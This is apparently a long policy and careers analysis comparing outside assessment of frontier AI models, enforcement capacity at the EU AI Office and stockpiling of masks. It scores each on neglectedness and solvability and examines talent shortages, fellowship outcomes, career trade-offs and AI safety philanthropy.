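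Little data is available to fill this gap. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) found no shared map of what governments and donors fund in research on AI and cybersecurity. *More AI safety research and project ideas I haven't seen*, a 2026 forum post, proposes a public database of how many people work on each approach to AI safety, because its author couldn't find one. For now, a comparison has to rely on scattered counts of staff and funding.

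### Why the staff counts don't match

80,000 Hours' staff scale gives 12 points for one person and two points fewer for each tenfold increase. On that scale, the 12,572 people at assurance companies in Britain score about 3.8. A frontier assessor with 50 staff, about the size of METR, scores 8.6, and a regulator's unit with 40 staff, like the AI Office unit that oversees the most advanced models, scores 8.8.

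The two assurance figures differ by a factor of about 250, but only because they are based on different definitions of assurance. The larger covers everyone at companies that check any kind of AI, including those that do bias audits for banks, while the smaller covers one organisation that tests frontier models. Neither figure is wrong, but someone could use the larger to claim that assurance is crowded or the smaller to claim that it is neglected.

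Scoring a single organisation also makes its field look more neglected than it is. A donor who scores only METR, for example, leaves out Apollo Research, the UK AI Security Institute and everyone else who does similar work.

Money figures can mislead too. British assurance companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. If that were spending on a problem, it would score just under 4, close to their staff score. The agreement proves little because value added is roughly wages plus profit, which measures the size of a business rather than the effort going into a problem.

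### A worked comparison

The following comparison is an illustration, and most of its inputs are guesses. It uses one narrow piece of work from each area:

- assessing frontier models from outside the companies that build them
- enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models
- stockpiling reusable masks for 30 million critical workers in the United States

**Neglectedness.** The UK AI Security Institute gets £66 million a year. If METR spreads its $71 million of pledges over three years, together they have more than $100 million a year, so frontier assessment scores about 6. A staff count of 300 would give it 7, but 80,000 Hours uses the lower score. The AI Office's two enforcement units have 71 people, which gives a score of 8.3.

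Assessment and enforcement each score 4 to 6 on solvability, assuming that doubling the effort on either would solve between 1% and 10% of the problem.

Masks need a different calculation, because making them is a repeated task. A full stock would cost between $50 million and $240 million a year over ten years, depending on the price of a mask. If buyers now spend $1 million a year, neglectedness is 10. Doubling that spending would pay for 2% of the stock at the lower price, so solvability is 4.6. If buyers spend $10 million, neglectedness falls to 8 but solvability rises to 6.6. The two scores add up to 14.6 in both cases, so the comparison doesn't depend on current spending, which nobody seems to have counted. At the higher price they add up to 13.2.

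**Scale.** Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a frontier AI disaster that would take away a billion years of healthy life. The expected annual loss is 10 million healthy years. Complete outside assessment scores 6 to 8 if it would prevent 1% to 10% of that loss, and enforcement scores the same on the same assumption. Masks also score 6 to 8 if a full stock would save 100 million healthy years in a severe pandemic and such a pandemic has a 0.1% to 1% chance of happening each year.

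| Work | Scale | Solvability plus neglectedness | Total | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks for critical workers | 6 to 8 | 13.2 to 14.6 | 19.2 to 22.6 | 20.9 |
| Enforcing EU rules for general-purpose models | 6 to 8 | 12.3 to 14.3 | 18.3 to 22.3 | 20.3 |
| Assessing frontier models | 6 to 8 | 10 to 12 | 16 to 20 | 18.0 |

The comparison has no winner. Masks rank first by midpoint, but all three ranges overlap, and 80,000 Hours would treat even the largest gap between midpoints, 2.9 points, as a close call.

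### What would reverse the order

Masks lead enforcement by only 0.6 points, a factor of two, and the price of a mask is enough to reverse their order. At $80 each, the highest current price, masks fall to 20.2 and enforcement narrowly leads. If a buyer could get good masks for $17, masks would lead again. Asking a few manufacturers for quotes could therefore improve this part of the comparison more than a long debate about neglectedness.

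The danger from AI matters more. If the expected loss from AI disasters were ten times larger, assessment and enforcement would each gain two points, putting enforcement first with 22.3 and assessment within a point of masks. Many experts might accept a larger figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that its panel thought several risks would still have at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic after practical countermeasures. However, some of the extra danger could come from people using AI to design pathogens, which would also raise the value of masks.

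The definition can also change the ranking. Using METR's staff score for the whole field would raise assessment to 20.6, above enforcement, while using the whole British market would lower assessment to 15.8. Solvability should also change with the definition.

The top line of the table also covers only masks, so it is weak evidence about complementary physical industries in general. Electrical transformers, for example, would be a much less promising choice for a donor, since paying customers are already financing new factories.

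### How the areas depend on one another

The scores for assurance and regulation can't simply be added together, because how much good each area does depends on the other. A rule that requires outside checks creates customers for assessors, and assessors' reports help regulators decide what to investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose that in some cases regulators should receive the full audit report while the public gets a summary.

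Some proposals would tie assurance and regulatory capacity even more closely together. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, recommends that licensed private auditors enforce safeguards against the misuse of AI in biology. The government would define the safety outcomes, and its technical bodies would supply standards for the audits. If those bodies were short of staff, the auditors might lack precise standards.

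More demand can also do harm if it comes too quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than good assessors can supply encourages assessors to cut corners. They want funders to pay for public reports, published at least quarterly, on how much auditing capacity exists and how good it is. Policymakers could then set requirements that assessors can meet, or pay for training first.

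Assessors and regulators also hire many of the same specialists. Suppose each useful audit takes a year's work from two specialists at an assessor and one at a regulator, who checks the report and acts on it. If the assessor has 38 specialists and the regulator has 22, the assessor can finish 19 audits a year and the regulator can handle 22. Hiring two more specialists at the assessor would add one audit a year, while hiring more at the regulator would add none, even though the regulator looks more neglected because it has fewer people.

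If two officials moved to the assessor, the total would rise from 19 to 20 without any new specialists entering the field. If five moved, it would fall to 17, because the regulator could no longer keep up. The balance between the assessor and the regulator matters, and a neglectedness score can't measure it. As with machine intelligence and physical capacity, it is usually better to add whichever complement is scarcer relative to what the other can use.

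80,000 Hours has a similar idea, which it calls the world portfolio. The organisation considers how people and money would ideally be divided among problems, and which problems are furthest from their ideal share. For assurance and regulation, the ideal share depends on how many audits the rules require and how much work each report creates for officials.

The missing part may also be outside all three areas. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from mid-2026, agrees that a law is only as effective as the office that enforces it. But its author thinks the AI Act could lead to no serious penalties, even for companies that plainly break it, unless politicians care more about the risks. Extra engineers at the AI Office might then find breaches that nobody punishes. The author, who runs a think tank that does advocacy to build political will, advises readers to discount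 the argument accordingly.

Since then, six large American companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, and California has passed two laws on private assessors. Political will created this demand, so assurance is now more likely to be short of assessors and access. In Europe, the AI Office has already sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, and its handling of the answers will be the next sign of a bottleneck. The office needs staff if the answers go unread for months, and political support if officials find breaches but their superiors do nothing.

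Masks depend much less on the other two areas, which is an advantage when nobody knows which part of AI oversight will fail. But a credible assessment showing that a model helps people make pathogens would give governments a stronger reason to buy masks, and a regulator could require employers to stock them.

### How long each kind of work takes

Work also has to be ready in time. Some recent examples give an idea of the delays:

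| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a company's risk report | METR's review for Anthropic, 2026 | 9 weeks |
| Turning a proposal into state law | Fathom's plan for private assessors, signed in California | 15 months |
| Filling a senior technical post | Lead scientific adviser at the AI Office | About 19 months after applications closed |
| Completing a large factory | Average for manufacturing projects above $100 million | About 26 months |

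These times are for single steps, and a whole project can take much longer. A new law needs a regulator, which then has to recruit staff. Many proposals never pass. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives the example of mandatory screening of DNA orders, which people have advocated for years but the United States still doesn't require. Assessment faces delays too, because technical standards usually take years to update, as Brundage and colleagues point out, while AI models can change within months.

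Dickens argues that people undervalue work that produces results quickly, and puts the chance of AI transforming society within five years at 25% to 75%. Suppose the chance is 20% a year, or about 67% over five years, and that a project is useful only if it is finished before the transformation. A project that takes three months keeps about 95% of its expected value, and one that takes three years keeps about 51%. That difference is about half a point on the scoring scale, slightly less than masks' lead over enforcement and small compared with the uncertainty about scale.

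The delay also varies within each area. A government can buy masks from existing factories long before a new factory opens. An experienced engineer can be useful to an assessor within weeks, while a student might need several years of training. A person should therefore use the time their own contribution would take, which may differ greatly from the area's average.

Neglectedness can change during the wait. METR's contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 would score 7.7. If METR spreads its new pledges over three years, they will provide about $24 million a year, which scores 7.3. If it spends them all in one year, the score falls to 6.3. Adding 40 people to the AI Office's enforcement units would lower their score from 8.3 to 7.9.

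The supply of people can change even faster. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, while 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on keeping AI systems under control and aligned with human intentions. If one fellow in 20 joined a frontier assessor, frontier assessment, a field of a few hundred people, would gain at least 100 more.

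But most of these fellowships train researchers. Their graduates may know little about gathering evidence for a legal case or running a production line, so those jobs could stay as hard to fill as before, even with a large supply of fellows. Someone who plans to spend two years training should estimate who will be doing the work in 2028 and which skills those people will still lack.

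## How people choose careers in these areas

Programmes that train people for AI safety and governance work reject almost all applicants, yet employers in the field say they can't find enough staff. Someone who wants to do neglected work therefore needs to know which jobs are hard to fill, as well as which areas are small.

### How many people are on their way

People usually enter these areas through a fellowship, typically a few months of supervised research. The review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and reports that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. If they all accepted 3%, 2,000 places would mean about 67,000 applications, but fewer applicants, since many people apply to several programmes.

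Far fewer people are training for governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for policy and governance jobs, and guesses that the number who finish each year is in the mid-hundreds. It calls the evidence on governance scarce and expresses less confidence about governance than about any other part of the field. Governance organisations publish almost nothing about whom they need, and the fullest public account dates from 2023, before the EU's AI Act became law.

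GovAI, a research organisation in London, received 18,000 applications to its governance programme in 2025 and took 81 fellows, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), though the director's introduction to the same report gives 74. Although GovAI more than doubled its places from 2024, an applicant's chances improved only slightly, from about one fellow for every 270 applications to about one for every 220.

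The review doesn't cover factories that make masks or electrical equipment. These factories presumably recruit mostly from the ordinary industrial workforce, so the number of AI fellows is a poor guide to competition for their jobs.

### What employers are short of

Most fellowships produce junior researchers, but employers mainly want senior ones who can work independently and supervise others. Research managers are especially hard to find. They don't have to be outstanding researchers, so a good manager from another technical field may have a better chance than they expect.

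Security specialists are also scarce. Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board listed information security skills, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Regulators need the same skills, but very few programmes teach them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* adds that AI models are becoming much better at finding security flaws, which makes future demand hard to predict.

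The limited evidence on governance points to shortages of experienced political operators and of people who combine technical and policy knowledge, who can, for example, judge whether a test of a model is sound and then write a rule that relies on it.

Organisations also struggle to hire senior operations staff, who run finance, recruitment and contracts. An organisation without a head of operations may not be able to take on more researchers until it has somebody to manage the growth.

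New laws could make the shortage of assessors worse. Massachusetts legislators have been considering a bill that would require yearly audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety practices, plus an outside evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Irwin reports that there aren't enough skilled people to staff such a demanding system (*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses teach some of the skills, told Irwin that very few people can answer both technical questions and questions about how a company governs itself. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is working on a federal bill with similar auditors, wants the government to do some of the work until there are enough auditors.

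These accounts rely mainly on employers and training programmes for claims of a shortage, and both benefit when more people apply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, written by someone who had been in the field for only four months, warns that a handful of organisations, especially the research fellowship MATS, wrote much of the material it draws on.

### METR's half-million-dollar jobs

In the summer of 2026, news outlets outside the field reported on the shortage. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese news report, said in its title that AI safety organisations couldn't hire people even for $500,000 a year. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* gave a similar account in September. Both relied on a Business Insider interview with Beth Barnes, the founder of METR.

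Barnes said that she would ideally have a team many times larger than METR's 35 or so people, that METR could raise the money for it, and that the supply of suitable people was the limit. The figure near $500,000 came from the top of a pay range in METR's job advertisements. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, for example, offered $286,000 to $503,000 for work on site in Berkeley, California. The interview is good evidence that METR wanted to grow faster than it could, but not that anyone turned down $503,000.

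METR seems to have raised its offers. In March, it advertised a job as *Member of Technical Staff, Research* at $250,000 to $450,000, which is 11% to 13% lower. The two jobs are different, so part of the gap may not be due to the shortage.

Even these salaries may not attract the people METR wants most. METR's *Careers* page promises base pay competitive with the top AI companies, but those companies also give their staff shares, and their technical employees can earn more than $1 million a year in total. An engineer who leaves one of them for METR may therefore take a large pay cut. METR in turn pays several times what the EU's AI Office does, so the regulator is at a severe disadvantage when both want the same specialist.

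METR's standards also limit how fast it can hire. A candidate may have to pass a coding test, take-home work, technical interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. METR could presumably fill more posts by accepting weaker candidates, but it lacks the experienced staff to train them.

### Why a short-staffed field is hard to enter

A shortage of mentors explains much of why employers are desperate to hire yet still reject applicants. Suppose a field has 50 senior researchers and each can supervise two newcomers. The field can take in 100 newcomers at a time, whether 500 people apply or 5,000. Each additional senior researcher would create two more places. Interviews with hiring managers by John Teichman of MATS are consistent with this explanation. Because experienced researchers are scarce, organisations look for recruits who need little supervision, which rules out most beginners.

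Some rejected applicants would probably have done well. Even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and staff at a fellowship with thousands of applicants can spend very little time on each. Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. This could mean that too few applicants meet the standard, or that hurried reviewers miss some who do.

A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuitable. If five programmes decide independently, a person with a 3% chance at each has about a 14% chance of getting into at least one. In practice, their decisions are related because they often look for the same things, although *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even similar programmes can have different criteria.

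Government jobs have formal barriers too. An American policy specialist usually has to spend a lot of time in Washington, and an EU specialist in Brussels. Some posts, including those at the EU's AI Office, are open only to certain nationalities, and others require a security clearance or a degree in law or policy. One commenter on the review complains that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States, Britain and the EU, and that the few open to the rest of the world are for technical people.

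Employers want applicants for operations jobs to know the field already. People usually learn it through fellowships, but these select for research ability. Some openings attract hundreds of applicants, but the employer considers almost none of them good enough. Finance and legal jobs are easier to enter from outside the field because they require less knowledge of AI.

GovAI is trying to break this circle. For summer 2026 it planned a new track for people with experience in areas such as communications, events, fundraising and programme management. Participants would spend three months on a practical project while learning about AI governance. If the track works, it could add more capacity than the same number of research places, because it trains people for jobs that most other programmes don't cover.

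These barriers affect how to read a neglectedness score. A count of 71 people in the AI Office's enforcement units suggests that one more person would add a lot, but the office has to be able to hire that person. A student without the right passport can't use the score to judge what they could achieve there.

### Does career advice change what people do?

Advice to choose neglected work can be correct and still have no effect, because readers may ignore it or already plan to do what it recommends. Most of the evidence on whether such advice works comes from 80,000 Hours, which has asked its users about this since its early years.

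80,000 Hours' first measure was the "significant plan change", a shift of at least 20% in someone's career plans that could plausibly be due to the organisation. It had collected 107 of these by December 2013, according to its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014). More than 60 came from a survey that asked users to be "brutally honest" about whether the organisation had significantly changed their plans. Of those who answered, 66 people (32%) said yes and 139 said no. Staff then judged from a few written sentences which changes counted, and 80,000 Hours (2014) said these judgements could be biased.

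A year later, 85 of 218 respondents (39%) said yes. That survey offered a $200 prize to one person chosen at random, according to 80,000 Hours' *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015). The prize may have helped by attracting people without strong feelings about the organisation. In a 2022 survey of its users, 61% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had influenced their careers more than any other resource connected with effective altruism.

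All these percentages depend on who chose to reply. Suppose 1,000 people read a careers website and 100 of them change their plans because of it. If half of those 100 answer the survey, but only a tenth of the other 900 do, 50 of the 140 respondents would report a change. The survey would give 36%, while the true figure is 10%.

The 2024 EA Survey covered the effective altruism movement rather than 80,000 Hours' own users. Asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% of respondents mentioned 80,000 Hours, more than anything except personal contacts. This is somewhat better evidence, since respondents didn't have to be fans of the organisation. But anyone who read its advice, disagreed and left the movement probably didn't answer.

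People can also be wrong about why they changed their minds. A computer science student who reads a guide to AI policy in a year when AI dominates the news may credit the guide for a decision that the news would have prompted anyway. The same problem made Scared Straight look successful. Asking people to be honest doesn't solve it, because they don't know what they would otherwise have done.

Job placements are easier to verify than changes of plan. *Half-year update* (2026) surveyed 91 employers and counted about 181 new placements through the 80,000 Hours job board. At the 45 organisations with usable answers, the board supplied about 21% of the top candidates. Weaker applications from the board had also increased, which is consistent with a field that has many applicants but few it can use. However, many of the people hired through the board might have seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

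The most convincing figures come from headhunting, in which 80,000 Hours sends employers lists of possible candidates. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports 491 searches since 2023 and 24 known placements where the search made some difference. In 15 cases during 2025, the employer hired someone who hadn't applied and whom it wasn't otherwise considering. 80,000 Hours makes a real attempt here to estimate what would have happened without the search, but it leaves out any good the recruits would have done in the jobs they gave up. There was only about one known placement for every 20 searches, but each search used to take just two to five hours of staff time.

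None of these figures compares people who got advice with similar people who didn't. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for individual advice in 2024 and held 1,317 calls, which users rated 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness on average. It could choose at random among the applicants it finds hardest to decide between, then compare the jobs of those who got calls and those who didn't a few years later. This would show whether the calls change careers, which the ratings don't measure.

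The surveys also don't show that people move into neglected areas in particular, since someone who answers yes may have left a neglected field for a fashionable one. 80,000 Hours has concentrated on advanced AI since early 2025, so if its advice works, it may also be making some of the areas it recommends more crowded.

### What fellows do afterwards

MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation in the field. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate school, temporary posts or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work.

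GovAI counts only longer-term governance jobs at a fixed date, while MATS counts work on AI safety more generally, so the two figures don't show that MATS is the better programme. MATS is also prestigious, so other programmes may place fewer of their fellows. A separate post about several fellowships also reached a figure near 80%, but its author gave reasons to distrust it.

Selection is a bigger problem. These programmes choose a small fraction of applicants, partly for talent and commitment, and many of those people would have found work in the field without a fellowship. In an invented example, two programmes each take 100 people:

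| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows who enter the field | 80 | 60 |
| Fellows who would have entered anyway | 70 | 20 |
| Extra people in the field | 10 | 40 |

Programme B adds four times as many people, although Programme A has the better record. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* makes a similar point, that a fellowship which accepts less committed people may lose more of them but has more room to change what they do. The best available comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 65% of them ended up in AI governance, GovAI's 60% would look much less impressive.

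The raw figures are more useful to an individual applicant. Someone who has won a place at GovAI resembles its earlier fellows, so 60% is a reasonable starting estimate of their chance of getting a longer-term governance job. That estimate doesn't apply to people still deciding whether to apply, since most applicants don't get in.

### What it costs to change subject

A person may also have the right kind of expertise but work in a different field. The best evidence on how hard it is to move such people comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health, its largest public funder, sometimes runs grant competitions on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how similar each competition's topic was to scientists' earlier work and looked at who entered. Scientists apply for a distant topic only if they expect enough money to make the change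 worthwhile, so their decisions can be used to estimate roughly how much money it takes to get them to change direction.

Getting scientists to change what they research is expensive. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers's own summary, reports that scientists would have to expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, a common amount of change in the data. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used a different measure and found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference in practice, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

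These sums are expected values, meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it. For example, a one-in-four chance at a $4 million grant has an expected value of $1 million. The money also pays for research, including staff and equipment, so the results don't imply that a scientist would demand a $4 million salary to change subject.

Scientists' decisions to enter a grant competition depended far more on how close their work was to its topic than on the size of the grant, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to the topic had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to enter as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. Larger grants also attracted more applicants.

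The dollar amounts probably don't apply to AI work. An established biologist may have a laboratory, a team and a reputation that are worth little in another field. A 25-year-old programmer has much less to lose by switching, and an engineer who tests models inside an AI company could do nearly the same work for METR. The importance of similarity between the old and new work is more likely to apply. Higher pay at METR should attract people who already test models, but it would do much less to attract people such as aircraft inspectors, even if their way of thinking would be valuable.

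This is a reason for someone choosing a career to look first at the neglected work closest to what they already do. A financial auditor could check the quality of AI audits, and someone who reviews drug applications already knows how a regulator questions a company's evidence. Neither would need to become an AI researcher first. A production engineer who makes disposable masks would have little new to learn at a respirator factory.

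Switching can still be worthwhile when its costs are high. Myers also found that the higher productivity of scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. In the 2018 draft, Myers was more cautious and judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal.

### A neglected job or a suitable one

Suppose Ana has tested companies' computer security for ten years and has two job offers. One is from a large firm that checks AI systems for banks, a crowded field in which she would be outstanding. The other is from a small regulator that enforces AI rules. It has trouble finding investigators, but the job is mostly drafting legal decisions, and Ana is slow at writing and dislikes it.

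An ordinary tester at the firm does 10 units of good a year. An ordinary investigator does 40, because the regulator's field is equally productive but has a quarter of the resources, and returns are logarithmic. Ana would do 30 units a year as a tester, three times the ordinary amount, but 10 as an investigator, a quarter of the ordinary amount.

Ana also has to consider who would do each job if she refused it. The firm has many good applicants and would hire someone who does 24 units a year. The regulator has a 20% chance of finding an ordinary investigator, who would do 40 units a year, and would otherwise leave the post empty. Without her, it can therefore expect 8 units a year (20% of 40).

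| Units of good per year | Neglected regulator | Crowded firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worker | 40 | 10 |
| Ana | 10 | 30 |
| Expected without Ana | 8 | 24 |
| Difference Ana makes | 2 | 6 |

Ana would do three times as much good in the crowded job as at the regulator, even though an ordinary person would do four times as much good at the regulator. The calculation leaves out what the people she displaces would do instead, which could raise either figure.

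The answer depends heavily on whether the regulator could find someone else. If the post would certainly stay empty without her, Ana would add 10 units by taking it, so she should. The two jobs are equally good if the regulator has a 10% chance of finding an ordinary investigator. Ana can't know the exact chance, but she can ask how long the post has been vacant and whether anyone else reached the final round.

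Ana should also ask the firm about its second-choice candidate. If that person were only an ordinary tester, Ana would add 20 units a year at the firm, and it would be the better option even if the regulator's post stayed empty.

Ana may also suit the regulator's work better than she thinks. If she were half as good as an ordinary investigator, rather than a quarter as good, she would do 20 units a year and add 12, twice what she would add at the firm. A few days of realistic trial work, such as drafting a decision from an old case, could change her choice. METR pays candidates for such trials, and other employers might agree to one if asked.

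Training could also change the answer. Suppose Ana could take a one-year fellowship, during which she would do no useful work, and come out three quarters as good as an ordinary investigator. At the regulator she would then do 30 units a year and add 22 a year, which comes to 88 over the following four years. If she didn't get the post and went back to testing, she would add 24 over those four years. Going straight to the firm would add 30 over all five years. The fellowship is therefore worth it if her chance of then getting the regulator's job is above about 9%, provided she can afford the year and the firm would still take her.

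Most applicants to a selective fellowship have less than a 9% chance of getting in, but Ana can apply without leaving her job. She would risk a few days' work on the application, and would give up the year only if she got in.

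## How funders choose, and whether neglect attracts money

A job at an assessor or a regulator exists only if somebody pays for it. Philanthropy matters most for work that has neither customers nor a public budget, including much of the outside checking of frontier models.

### Who pays

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 philanthropic funders of AI safety, including Manifund itself, which runs a donation platform. Many of its figures, last updated on 1 November 2026, are best guesses from public information.

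| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not known | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
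| Total | About $566 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. The least certain of the large figures is for the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By 1 November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June.

Governments and companies also pay for research. An American programme called AI Forge offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects that include assurance. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, partly from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing that it values at $250 million over five years, but they can't use it to pay salaries.

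Investors put about $626 million into AI safety companies in 2025, up from $369 million in 2024, according to New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026). New Market Pitch sells market research and may define safety companies broadly.

Individual donors can give any amount through Manifund, but personal advice is mostly for large donors. Coefficient Giving looks for donors who give at least $250,000 a year, and Longview for those who give at least $1 million.

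### Totals by area

Nobody seems to have published funding totals for assurance, regulatory capacity and complementary industries, and funders sort their grants in other ways. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives one combined figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people), and a grant to an assessor could fall under any of the three. The combined figure was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and should pass $1 billion in 2026.

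Biosecurity is the grant category closest to protective industries such as masks and air disinfection. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. But biosecurity also covers work unrelated to manufacturing, so these figures are only an upper limit on what Coefficient Giving spent on protective equipment in that category.

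The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outsider's breakdown based on the websites of 89 recipients, estimates that about $29 million of $34 million went to AI and $2.6 million to biosecurity. It doesn't divide the AI money any further. Someone could sort the grants of the six largest funders into the three areas in a few weeks, which would improve every neglectedness score in this field.

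### A few dozen grantmakers

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. If they allocated all of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026, each would handle an average of $31 million to $62 million.

Coefficient Giving's hiring post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gives a similar figure. A new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and if the job went unfilled, the money would usually go unspent for another year. The team had already closed one call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time looking for people to start new organisations.

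One commenter, who has sometimes made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund's temporary evaluators move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so he couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to do the same.

The reply was that some of these organisations want money from other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard, and others are waiting for staff to review them. The new grantmakers would also spend most of their time working out what is missing and finding founders for it, which takes far longer than judging applications. The shortage of grantmakers therefore explains missing organisations better than it explains gaps in the budgets of well-known ones.

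Coefficient Giving has tried to get more out of its existing staff. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an AI safety institute. Having fewer approvers saves time but leaves fewer people to spot mistakes.

A grantmaker who is short of time also has a reason to prefer large grants, because a $50,000 project can take nearly as long to investigate as a $5 million one. Other funders now make some of the small grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, averaging about $7,200. But a lack of money can still limit small projects. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications and funded 33. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed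 projects got nothing from that round.

The shortage of staff doesn't guarantee anyone a job. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively and that staff time was the main limit on its work. By mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, and Manifund found none at Longview, Macroscopic or Astralis two weeks later.

### One funder's limits

Coefficient Giving supplies about 72% of the 2025 total in the table and 54% of the 2026 total. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also puts Coefficient Giving's share of philanthropic money well above half. When one funder is this large, the projects it can't or won't support may have few other sources of funding.

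Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. American law bars private foundations from funding election campaigns and penalises them for grants earmarked for lobbying. Other limits come from choice or reputation. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that its advisers consider outstanding, and some conservative groups working on AI policy may not be a good fit for it.

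Some groups also have reasons to refuse the money. A European policy group is more persuasive when it has European donors, and a right-of-centre group when it has right-of-centre donors. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grantees want less than half of their income to come from any one source.

For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. It was trying to attract donors and published no calculation. The claim is also more than a year old, and new donors may since have taken some of the best opportunities. In Manifund's figures, giving by everyone except Coefficient Giving rises from about $157 million in 2025 to $852 million in 2026. The 2025 figure is too low because it leaves out Astralis, but the growth is still large.

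Applying for funding is easiest where a funder has an open call for proposals. On 1 November, Coefficient Giving had two open calls, one for training and other ways of building the field, and one for programmes and events. Neither was specifically for assessors, regulators or factories. Its AI governance call, *Request for Proposals*, had a deadline of 25 January 2026.

Someone who wants to start an assessor can also seek funding from Project Tailwind, which Coefficient Giving launched in September and which offers founders from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The May hiring post listed specialised third-party auditors among the missing projects. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, also from Coefficient Giving, suggests that most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project working on them, mainly because nobody promising has applied. If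 so, part of the neglect is due to a lack of founders, which a new donor can't fix with money alone.

Smaller funders also have reputations to protect. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's managers didn't put forward some applications that its evaluators had recommended, saying they didn't want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. They now consult a panel of outside organisations on disputed grants. Having many funders helps less if they all avoid the same controversies.

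### Research and lobbying

Some people conclude that donors should switch from funding research to funding lobbying. Research charities can get money from foundations, companies and governments, while groups that mainly lobby depend far more on individuals. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a related argument, and its author runs a think tank that does advocacy. Others who favour lobbying advise donors or are setting up services to do so, and would gain if more people took their advice.

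The legal limits on foundations are a good reason to expect lobbying to be neglected, since they would keep money away even from excellent work. But tax law also makes lobbying more expensive for American donors, who can usually deduct gifts to research charities but not gifts to groups that mainly lobby. If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents per dollar, giving $100 to research costs $65, so lobbying has to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar given to be the better choice.

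It is also hard to tell whether lobbying worked. A governance grantmaker quoted in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* said that results in policy work come slowly, that people learn little from them, and that advocates often disagree about which of their actions helped. A donor could fund a campaign for years without learning whether it changed a vote.

Lobbying has some large backers. Tallinn's stated priorities include liability laws and speed limits for AI. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, an advocacy group, and says it wants tighter export controls on advanced chips, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors. A company's donation can make AI policy less neglected without helping the policies the company would dislike, so lobbying for strict rules on AI developers may stay short of money even as total political spending grows.

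### What Anthropic's wealth could change

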